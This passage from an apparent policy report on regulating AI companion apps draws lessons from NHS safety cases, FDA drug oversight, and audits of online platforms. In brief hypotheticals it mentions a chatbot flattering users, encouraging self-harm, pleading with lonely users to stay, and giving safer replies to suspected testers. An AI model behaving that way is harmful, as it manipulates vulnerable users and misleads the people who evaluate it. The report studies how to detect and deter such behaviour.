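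The organisations also have few people to do the checking. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports that a follow-up study found they had, on average, the equivalent of 1.1 full-time clinical safety officers. The average organisation had 83 installations, or roughly 75 for each full-time officer. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

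The researchers, some of whom sell clinical safety services, did not measure harm to patients or read the safety cases that did exist, so their figures can't show whether a good safety case protects patients. The figures do show that a legal duty achieves little if nobody monitors it. No central body tracks compliance with the two standards, and the standards don't provide for auditing a safety case's quality. The researchers know of safety cases that were lightly edited templates or were copied from another organisation.

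### Evidence that the argument changed the product

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers of advanced AI could repeat these mistakes. They object that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI justify a finished system shortly before release, on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. An AI safety case that begins after the important decisions may become another exercise in paper safety. They also note that the Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's "risk cases", so renaming safety cases is unlikely to be enough.

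Feakins and colleagues apply their approach to deceptive models and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the same objection holds for a companion app. If the provider trained its model on users' ratings and tested for flattery only afterwards, the safety case could record the flattery but would come too late to prevent it.

A regulator can ask what the provider changed because of its safety case. Suppose the example app's provider dropped a late-night notification that brought in $300,000 a year after finding that it was making users lose sleep. A company that wanted only a persuasive document would have little reason to give up that money. If a provider has never delayed a launch or removed a feature because of its safety case, its product may be unusually safe, but more likely nobody used the safety case to make decisions.

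### Conditions a regulator can check

A regulator cannot see whether a provider is sincere, but it can check for five conditions that make a false argument harder to produce.

| Condition | What the regulator checks | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Someone independent tries to break the argument | The challenger's report, the hours spent, and the provider's answer to each objection | An adviser approves documents without reading them, as QinetiQ did |
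| Raw data are available | Whether the challenger can regrade the original conversations and run new ones | A summary conceals unfinished work, as at the Nimrod handover |
| Unfavourable results are included | Whether every test in a log, which the provider fills in before each test, appears in the safety case | The provider repeats a test until it passes |
| A named officer signs | Whether the officer has read the evidence and can stop a launch | Everyone assumes that somebody else has checked |
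| Falsehood is punished | Whether the likely penalty exceeds the gain from lying | A confident claim costs nothing |

Access to raw data makes checking much faster. Suppose the provider submits 3,000 simulated crisis conversations and reports no failures, although 30 of them contain encouragement of self-harm. If the regulator's clinicians read 300 at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Reading 300 conversations takes 25 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000.

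Sampling cannot reveal tests that the provider left out. If the app fails in 1 crisis conversation in 1,000, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A provider that runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of at least one clean result, and could submit only that result, with genuine data. The log prevents this if the regulator or the challenger holds a copy.

The penalty for a false claim has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. If a false claim is worth $5 million to the provider and the regulator would discover it one time in ten, only a penalty above $50 million makes lying unprofitable. If access to the data raises the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty above $10 million is enough. The law should punish providers for making false statements and hiding results, but not for honestly reporting bad results, since that would give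 them another reason not to test.

A signature is useful only if the officer who signs has authority. The ministry's Nimrod team gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. The officer at a companion-app provider needs the power to stop a launch and to withdraw an update, and the regulator should be able to read any objections the officer raised.

### Who pays the auditor

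An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Facebook's privacy assessors worked under such an arrangement, and the same problem could arise under the audits that California legislators have proposed for chatbots. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a set of recommendations by researchers from several US institutions, calls on policymakers to designate trusted third-party evaluators and require developers to give external auditors access to their models.

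A provider can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. For example, providers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee from it. A second auditor could repeat one audit in ten, so that careless auditors risk being removed from the regulator's list.

But changing who pays is not enough. QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not BAE, and still signed off work it had not read. The regulator should therefore judge auditors by what they find. It could plant a few faults, for example by telling the provider to label ten harmful replies as safe, and count how many the auditor reports.

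### Crash-test ratings for companion apps

Goutbeek proposes that an independent body rate AI companions the way the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates cars. Euro NCAP began in 1997, when European law required only a basic frontal crash test and buyers had almost no way to compare cars. It runs tougher tests and publishes the results as star ratings. Governments, motoring organisations, consumer groups and insurers sit on its board.

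Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but its ratings affect sales. When the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Manufacturers that had resisted the programme later sponsored tests of their own cars, much as Grossman and Milgrom would predict once buyers can compare products easily. Goutbeek also cites research in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Some of that difference may be due to who buys safer cars and how they drive, but this research is better evidence than exists for either infusion-pump or NHS safety cases.

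The body would test how companions handle crises, flattery, manipulation and different languages. It should publish a separate score for each hazard, because a model that does well in crisis conversations can do badly on attachment, as Gemini did in the tests described earlier. It would also have to retest often and use accounts that the provider cannot recognise, because a provider can change its app overnight or give safer replies to suspected testers.

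Ratings work best when customers want the quality being rated. Most car buyers want protection in a crash, but a lonely user may prefer a companion that pleads with him to stay. Parents, schools and app stores could still act on a poor score, and a regulator could require the app to display it. The ratings would mainly support P3 and P5, since outside testers can observe a chatbot's replies and safeguards much more easily than its effects on users over several months.

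### A provider with seven employees

All this is a heavier burden for a firm of seven people than for OpenAI. But seven people can run an app with 2 million users if they license the model, so a regulator should base the requirements on the number and vulnerability of users, not the number of staff.

By OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, a provider with 20,000 users would have about 30 in crisis each week, which makes 1,560 crisis conversations a year if each has one a week. If the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 1 in 10,000 of those conversations, the provider would see this happen about once every six years. It therefore cannot learn much about its failure rate from its own records, and depends more on tests before launch than a large provider does.

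The firm could run those tests. Reading 3,000 simulated conversations would take about 2% of seven people's annual working hours, although the firm would have to hire a clinician. It could not run a trial with 2,300 people in each arm, because that would need nearly a quarter of its users. Small providers could pool their users for such trials, and a regulator could supply a common hazard list and secret test conversations. The copied NHS safety cases show the danger of sharing too much, so each firm would still have to explain how its persona, memory and users differ from those in the shared evidence.

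A seven-person firm should still have its safety argument challenged independently, because the officer who signs it is probably a founder and everyone's job depends on the launch. An outside challenger might need only three days for a simple app. The firm can also reduce the work by leaving out features such as user-made characters and long-term memory until it has the evidence to defend them.

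## What drug companies were made to show and report

Drug companies have had to explain their products to US regulators since 1938. Medicine has a long record of such compelled explanations, accounts of a product's risks and safeguards that a company must give by law or by order. Some of these requirements kept useless or dangerous drugs off the market. Others were easy to evade, and one lasted so long that it probably kept patients from a drug they needed.

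### Proof before sale

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the company had supplied little clinical evidence and no data on long-term toxicity. Merrell put intense pressure on her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually appeared around the world. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell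 had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge.

Congress passed a stricter law in October 1962. Companies now had to show through well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. They also could not sell it until the FDA approved it, whereas under the old law a drug could go on sale if the FDA did nothing. People argued for the next two decades about whether the new law delayed useful medicines. The argument died down after 1992, when companies began to pay fees that support the FDA's reviews in return for commitments on review speed.

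The 1962 law also authorised the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. Thirty panels of six experts examined the companies' evidence for about 3,400 products between 1966 and 1969. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these ineffective drugs for years and presumably thought they helped, so popularity was poor evidence that a drug worked.

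This review went far more slowly than approvals of new drugs. The FDA had finished 98% of it by 1984, but its page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a group of hormone tablets in May 2026, in a case whose original file number dates from 1976. The page also lists five proceedings that are still open, and companies may keep selling the drugs until those proceedings end. Merrell lost sales through delay because it could not sell thalidomide until Kelsey was satisfied, whereas a company whose drug is already on sale earns money for as long as the argument continues. Companion apps are already on sale, so a regulator that asks for proof now is in a weaker position than Kelsey was.

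The FDA also checks companies' analyses against the underlying evidence. Turner (2005) explains in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* that reviewers typically go back to the protocol, the plan the company filed before the trial, to make sure the company did not choose its hypothesis after seeing the results. A researcher interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* praised the agency for running its own analyses on individual patients' data, including different ways of handling dropouts.

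Leaving dropouts out of the analysis can make a drug look much better than it is. Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 70 improve by 5 points, and 30 get worse by 10 points and quit. The average improvement is 5 points among those who stayed, but only half a point among all 100. A regulator that receives only the company's average cannot detect that the dropouts were excluded.

European regulators have relied more on companies' own analyses. In 2014 they assessed new drugs without electronic patient-level data, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. Rueckbeil (2024) told a meeting of patient and professional groups that the European Medicines Agency could request such data but did not receive it by default (*Clinical trials raw data pilot*). The agency aims for routine submission by 2028, according to the Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical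 Trial Raw Data*.

### Study 329

The best-documented example of why raw data matter is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the US and Seroxat in the UK. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began the trial in 1994. Psychiatrists at 12 North American centres enrolled 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug) or a placebo. A 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015).

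Fourteen years later, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol and found that paroxetine had failed. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as clinically meaningful. The 2001 article reported four other outcomes as significant, but none was in the protocol. According to its full report, the company chose them about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm this and did not receive one.

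The accounts of harm also differed. The table shows how many patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or injured themselves.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The way adverse events were coded, grouped and left out made the drug look safer without any need to invent data. The company's coding system put most of these events under "emotional lability", a term that could also describe a teenager who cries easily. The article grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, so the grouping made a fourfold difference look less than twofold. The article also left out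 types of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. Finally, some events were on the patients' original forms but missing from the company's listings. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 31 paroxetine patients and found 159 adverse events, 23 more than the listings contained.

GSK made about 77,000 pages available for checking, but only through a remote computer system so slow to use that one person effectively had to do the reading. The team therefore examined only 93 of the 275 patients' forms, mainly those of people who had left the trial, and found at least 1,000 pages missing.

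The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It included events from when patients were coming off the drugs, which accounts for some of the difference, and Le Noury and colleagues concede that others might classify a few cases differently. One of them had testified against GSK as an expert witness, and a law firm had paid another for his opinion in a class action over the trial. They reduced the risk of bias by coding the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they published their data so that others could check. GSK replied that the 2001 article reflected the investigators' honest views and was not false or misleading.

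Even an honest report of Study 329 could not have settled whether antidepressants make adolescents suicidal, because the trial was too small. The FDA combined 24 trials of nine antidepressants, covering more than 4,400 young patients, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of those on a drug and 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. By the formula used earlier for chatbot trials, reliably detecting that difference takes about 1,140 people in each group, and Study 329 had about 90. Regulators therefore needed trials from several companies, with the events classified sensibly in each. Antidepressants have carried a prominent warning about this risk since 2004.

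A companion-app provider could obscure its results in similar ways. Suppose reviewers find ten conversations in a month where the example app encouraged self-harm, but file seven under "inappropriate tone". The official count is then three, so a trigger set at four does not fire. The regulator would notice only by reading the conversations, or at least a sample from the neighbouring categories.

### What the Paxil case cost GSK

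In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. GSK settled by agreeing to post summaries of its studies online, as the Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data* reports. The summaries later let Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014), in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, analyse the company's trials, including the unpublished ones, without asking GSK for them.

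British authorities investigated for four and a half years whether GSK had withheld the adolescent data, and in 2008 they decided not to prosecute because the law at the time was not clear enough. GSK (2008) said it had acted properly and had informed regulators when it identified a possible risk. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (Jackson, 2009) examines the gaps in a duty of candour that people had assumed drug companies owed the regulator. A rule that companion-app providers must be "transparent about risks" could also be too unclear to enforce in court, so it should specify which tests, incidents and data a provider has to disclose, and when.

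US prosecutors had more success in 2012, when GSK agreed to plead guilty to three criminal counts and pay $3 billion. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, prosecutors alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute the misleading article, and had not made available data from two other trials in which paroxetine also failed to help young patients. GSK's plea on paroxetine covered false and misleading labelling for patients under 18, and the $3 billion also resolved claims about several other drugs. The illegal promotion had ended in 2003, so the penalty came too late to protect anyone who took the drug because of it.

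The journal has not retracted the 2001 article. It attached an expression of concern in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer had not plausibly alleged that a scientific article is a consumer product (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The journal was still reviewing the article then.

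### The duty to publish trial results

A 2007 US law addresses hidden trials more generally by requiring sponsors to register the trials it covers on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and to post the results there even if no journal publishes them. Sponsors generally have 12 months to post results after collecting the final data on the main outcome. Anyone can see which registered trials have no results after the deadline, so researchers could build an automatic tracker of overdue trials.

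Many trial results still go unreported. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, and found that 46% had summary results in the registry. When journal articles and conference abstracts were also counted, 58% had reported results within two years and 81% within five. These percentages do not show how many sponsors broke the law, because the law does not cover every trial.

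The US law's limited coverage is part of the problem. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on the US registry that had finished more than 395 days earlier and still had no results there. The tracker counted only 4 of them as covered by the US law, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. That count was too low because the tracker included only trials from 2017 onwards, and a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from the previous ten years. Neither British nor EU law required the universities to post results for the other 1,464.

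Enforcement was also slow. The FDA did not get workable rules for fining sponsors until 2016, nine years after Congress passed the law. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* still described underreporting as a problem in 2025. The same law let the agency fine companies that failed to finish the post-approval safety studies they had promised, but by 2018 it had never done so, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*.

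As argued earlier, companies reveal what they know when buyers treat silence as bad news. This helps explain the result, because patients rarely check whether a university is late with its results, and doctors can hardly refuse a drug because of one blank entry in a registry. A registry of chatbot tests would have the same weakness unless a missing result had an automatic consequence. For example, an app store could refuse updates to an app until the provider posted the results of its last registered test.

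### Safeguards for dangerous drugs

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require manufacturers to run a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, for drugs that are too useful to ban but too dangerous to sell in the ordinary way. The simplest REMS consist of leaflets for patients and letters to doctors. Others restrict who may prescribe or dispense the drug, or require evidence such as a blood test before the pharmacist hands it over. In May 2023, 63 drugs or groups of drugs had a REMS, and 59 of those included such restrictions, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

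Finding out whether these programmes work has proved hard. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* notes that in 2013 the health department's inspector general questioned whether the FDA had adequate evidence to tell if the programmes were achieving their goals. The evidence since then has been mixed. A manufacturer can easily count the leaflets it has sent or the doctors it has trained, but neither number shows whether fewer patients were harmed.

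A programme for fast-acting fentanyl did better. These products, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth, are for sudden pain in people with cancer who already take opioids. The same dose can kill someone who isn't used to opioids. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* examined prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, before and after the programme restricted distribution. Total prescribing fell only temporarily, but the share that went to patients without known opioid tolerance fell and stayed lower.

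The programme had a more precise aim than changing the total number of prescriptions, and researchers could use insurance records that the manufacturers did not control to check whether it was met. Anyone who counted only total prescriptions would have concluded that the effect wore off. The study had no comparison group, so other efforts to curb opioid prescribing may explain part of the change.

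### When a safeguard costs more than it saves

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that does not respond to other treatment. Rarely, it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients died soon after the drug's launch in Finland in the 1970s, so when the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required regular blood tests. From 2015, the monitoring was run under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which required doctors and pharmacies to be certified, every patient to be registered, and the pharmacist to verify a recent blood count before dispensing the drug. The tests were weekly for six months, then every two weeks for six months, then monthly for as long as treatment lasted.

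The danger does not last nearly as long. It is highest in the first month and minimal after a year, according to *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found only two cases of the most severe form in 11,361 patient-years of treatment beyond the second year. Monthly testing over that time would take about 136,000 blood tests, or 68,000 for each case.

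An estimated 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from clozapine, but fewer than 10% generally receive it in the United States. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers heard that delays caused by the programme had led to worse symptoms, hospital admissions and, in some cases, suicide attempts. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports that they voted 14 to 1 to end the programme. The FDA stopped expecting compliance in February 2025 and formally ended the programme that June, though it still recommends the blood tests.

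*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of about 200,000 US adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Before the REMS ended in 2025, new clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.9 a month per 10,000 patients not yet on the drug. They then rose gradually, to 26.5 by April 2026. But the share of patients taking clozapine rose only from 6% to 7%, so the REMS paperwork was probably not the only obstacle.

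The increase is also less certain than it looks. The average number of new prescriptions fell from 154 to 140 a month, and the rate rose because the number of patients in the data fell much more. If the patients who remained were more seriously ill, the rate could have risen without any change in doctors' habits. The study measured prescribing, so it does not show whether more patients have since suffered from the blood disorder.

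The blood tests made sense in a patient's first months, but the requirement continued at a fixed rate after the risk had fallen. Safeguards in a companion app could outlast their purpose in the same way. Suppose the example app interrupts every conversation about grief with a crisis message because an early model handled grief badly. If the provider never checks whether the current model has the same fault, the message may drive away bereaved users for no benefit. The provider should record how many people each safeguard helps and how many it deters, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it.

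### Reports from companies and records from insurers

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, so the FDA also monitors drugs after approval. The 1962 law requires manufacturers to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly. The FDA stores the reports in a database and searches them for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new risk.

Analysts usually don't know how many people took a drug without any problem, so they cannot calculate a rate of harm from these reports. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* lists among the standard methods. It tests whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

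PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the event for the drug, *b* is the number of other reports for that drug, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs combined. Suppose a new drug has 1,000 reports, 40 of which concern liver failure, while other drugs have 200,000 reports, 2,000 of which concern liver failure. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4, which is high enough to call for an investigation.

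The ratio can mislead in both directions. If a news story prompts 3,000 patients to report that the drug makes them sick, liver failure's share falls to 40 of 4,000 reports. The ratio drops to 1 and the signal disappears, although the drug is as dangerous as before. If the news story is about liver failure, the ratio can rise without any additional harm. Analysts therefore treat a signal as a reason to look further, not as a finding. *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* describes how reviewers who identify a possible problem may test it in larger databases before the FDA changes the label, restricts the drug or, rarely, removes it from sale.

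A system that depends on companies' reports also fails when a company leaves something out. GSK pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to report safety data about Avandia, a diabetes drug. Between 2001 and 2007 it omitted information about several studies from its required reports, including two that it had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The penalty was about $243 million. Avandia now carries warnings about heart failure and heart attacks.

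The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found that the FDA relied heavily on manufacturers to report safety problems. The 2007 law therefore required the FDA to look for these problems itself. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 and moved from a pilot to the full system in 2014. Sentinel draws mainly on insurance claims, which record the prescriptions patients fill and the hospital care they receive. The data stay with many separate organisations, and the FDA can put the same question to all of them without asking the manufacturer.

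The FDA can calculate rates because the records include patients who were not harmed. Suppose 500,000 people start one diabetes drug and 500,000 start another, and within a year 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second are hospitalized with heart failure. The rates are 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, and news coverage would do little to change them.

Sentinel cannot easily show what caused the difference. Doctors may give the first drug to patients who are already more ill, and insurance claims contain little about how ill someone was. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* identifies the lack of random assignment and the poor measurement of patients' characteristics as obstacles to using such data in regulatory decisions. The Sentinel team is adding electronic health records, which contain more clinical detail, according to *Broadening the reach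 of the FDA Sentinel system*.

### What happened if the company did nothing

The duties that worked best did not depend on a company volunteering bad news.

| Duty | What happens if the company does nothing |
|---|---|
| Prove a new drug works | The drug stays off the market |
| Prove an old drug works | The drug can stay on sale until the FDA decides |
| Post trial results | The registry entry stays empty, and the FDA may or may not impose a fine |
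| Verify a blood test before dispensing | The pharmacist does not dispense the drug |
| Report harm after approval | The FDA may not notice the harm |
| None (Sentinel) | The FDA can still examine the records |

A company readily hands over its evidence when it can't sell the drug otherwise. It has much less reason to report promptly that a drug it already sells is harming people, and the prospect of a fine many years later was not enough to make GSK do so. Sentinel avoids this problem because other organisations hold the data.

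Access to the original records mattered as much as the deadline for supplying them. The 2001 article on Study 329 had passed a journal's review, but its readers could not tell that "emotional lability" included suicidal teenagers. The protocol and the patients' forms showed this, and they existed only because the company had to write them before it knew the trial's results.

Blocking drugs by default protected Americans from most of the damage that thalidomide did elsewhere, but a similar barrier delayed treatment for people who needed clozapine. A regulator that uses such a barrier should review it as the evidence changes and count the people it prevents from getting the product.

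### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A drug stays the same after approval. Paroxetine was the same compound in 2015 as it had been in 1994, so a reanalysis of Study 329 still applied to the tablets doctors were prescribing. Recruitment for that trial took almost three years, during which a companion app that changed every week would have gone through about 150 versions. Its provider could argue that the results described a product that no longer existed. One approval before launch would therefore protect app users much less than it protects patients. A regulator would also have to approve the provider's rules for deciding which updates need new evidence, and check that the provider followed them.

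Drug researchers also know the dose. In Study 329, researchers brought every patient on paroxetine to 20 milligrams a day by the fourth week, and staff counted the capsules patients returned. Patients who repeatedly took less than 80% or more than 120% of their capsules had to leave the trial. Companion app users decide how long to talk. Hours are also a poor measure of dose, because one user may spend an evening discussing football while another spends it going over reasons to die. A provider therefore can't prescribe a safe number of conversations.

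People get most dangerous drugs through a doctor, who can refuse to prescribe, start with a low dose, or notice later that a patient is getting worse. The warning on antidepressants works largely through doctors, who are supposed to read it and watch their young patients. A lonely person can download a companion app without anyone asking about his history, so the provider has to do more of the screening and follow-up itself. Doctors are not a perfect safeguard, though. Prosecutors alleged that GSK promoted Paxil for children by giving doctors who might prescribe it dinners, lunches and spa treatments.

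A company must also name each intended use of a drug in its application, and promoting the drug for any other use is illegal, which is how US prosecutors could punish GSK over paroxetine. The provider of a general chatbot does not have to say whether it is meant for homework help or emotional support. Unless the provider truthfully describes the foreseeable uses, as P1 requires, a regulator has no stated purpose to judge the evidence against.

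Sentinel also could not monitor companion apps the way it monitors drugs. An insurer has a record that a patient filled a prescription for paroxetine and later went to hospital. It may have a record of an admission for self-harm, but not of the patient talking to a chatbot for four hours a day. Only the app's provider and the user have that information, so independent monitoring would depend on linking the app's records to health records.

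Regulators of companion apps could have better records than the FDA, because a provider can keep every message its app sends, while no drug company has a record of what its product did inside each patient. If the law required providers to keep those messages and let independent reviewers sample them, a dispute like the one over Study 329 could take weeks rather than 14 years.

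## What online platforms were made to explain about their risks

Online platforms resemble companion apps more closely than drugs do, because both platforms and apps change constantly and reach users without a doctor in between. Since 2012, authorities in the United States, Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom have ordered platforms to explain their risks. The platforms have written thousands of pages in response, but few products are known to have changed as a result.

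### Facebook's privacy assessor

In 2012 Facebook settled a case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments.

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica illicitly collected data about Facebook users from 2014 to 2016, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the US privacy group EPIC. The data covered up to 87 million people, because an app could collect information about its users' friends as well as its users. PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 covered much of this period. In a redacted copy obtained by EPIC (2018), PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to protect users.

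Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* quotes PwC as saying that its opinion was "based upon" the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. An assessor who starts from management's list can confirm that every control on it works and still miss a danger that management left out. By the time PwC finished, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused user data. Redactions hide exactly what PwC tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked about such cases. The Daily Herald reports that earlier assessments were similarly favourable and that none named an individual author.

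An assessor of the example app could make the same mistake by confirming that the app displays a helpline number whenever the crisis detector raises an alert, without learning that the detector misses most crises.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the 2012 order. The FTC alleged that Facebook had used deceptive settings to share people's information with apps their friends had installed, and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules (FTC, 2019). A new order now requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's statements. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove the firm that does the work (FTC, 2019).

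PwC had become more critical even before the new order took effect. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* (2019) describes an assessment written after the scandal, which found that Facebook had mismanaged the privacy training it was supposed to give its employees. So the old rules allowed a critical report but did not require the work that would have produced one earlier. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. That is some evidence that independent testing helps, although the new assessor also had good reason to be suspicious because of Facebook's past.

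### How Facebook counted complaints in Germany

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required social networks to publish a report twice a year on how they handled complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, 2019, in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). In its first report, Facebook counted 886 complaints in six months, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000.

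The difference came largely from the way Facebook took complaints. Users could report a post through the ordinary reporting tool or fill in a separate form for complaints under the new law. Facebook counted only the complaints made through the form (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany*, 2019), so the total of 886, though made up of real complaints, was a poor measure of how many users had complained.

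In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, 4% of the maximum. The office said Facebook's report gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content there was and how the company dealt with it, according to Basic Thinking (2019). DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reports that Facebook called the law unclear and planned to object to the fine. A company that can choose between two readings of a reporting rule will probably choose the one that makes it look better, so the rule should specify which complaints count.

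The office, the Bundesamt für Justiz, had few other ways to respond and could not order a network to correct a deficient report. It testified that by the end of May 2020 it had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the law and imposed one fine, which was not yet final. A later bill in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, proposed to let the office order corrections and to make the reports easier to compare.

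A companion-app provider could repeat Facebook's error without hiding anything. Suppose users of the example app send 40 serious reports a month, 30 through the chat and 10 through a form on the website. If the provider counts only the forms, it records 10 reports a month, below the trigger of 25. The monitoring plan therefore has to cover every way a report can arrive, including letters from families and lawyers.

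### Risk assessments and audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much more than a count. Its strictest duties took effect in August 2023 and apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fortune (2024) reported that there were 25 such platforms. Few companion apps are close to that size, and the example app is not.

Each of these platforms must assess its "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and users' mental health. It must consider how its design, such as the way it chooses which posts people see, contributes to each risk, and then take reasonable measures to reduce that risk. It must also make a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

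An independent auditor checks every year whether the platform has met its obligations. The auditor is entitled to see relevant data and visit the company's premises. Its opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Because the platform chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient, although the Act restricts what other work it can do for the company.

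The first assessments were due in the summer of 2023, but platforms did not have to publish them until after the first audits, and most appeared in late November 2024. They typically listed risks, rated each one and described the measures already in place. A coalition of civil-society groups that reviewed them in 2025 objected that the platforms wrote more about what users post than about how the platforms' own design adds to the danger. The groups also found little data that outsiders could use to check whether the measures worked. For example, a report might mention parental controls without giving the share of families who switch them on.

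In the same 15 months, a companion-app provider might replace its model several times.

Independent researchers can do some of the checking if the law gives them access. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, describes how companies withdrew access they had once allowed. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University in 2021. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal route to the data they need to study systemic risks.

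Belli argues that outsiders will find chatbots harder to audit than social networks. Researchers can collect public posts, but only the user and the provider can see a chatbot conversation. The Singapore researchers showed that outsiders can test companion apps with invented users. Outsiders can find out how often real users have similar conversations only if users donate their conversations or the provider opens its records.

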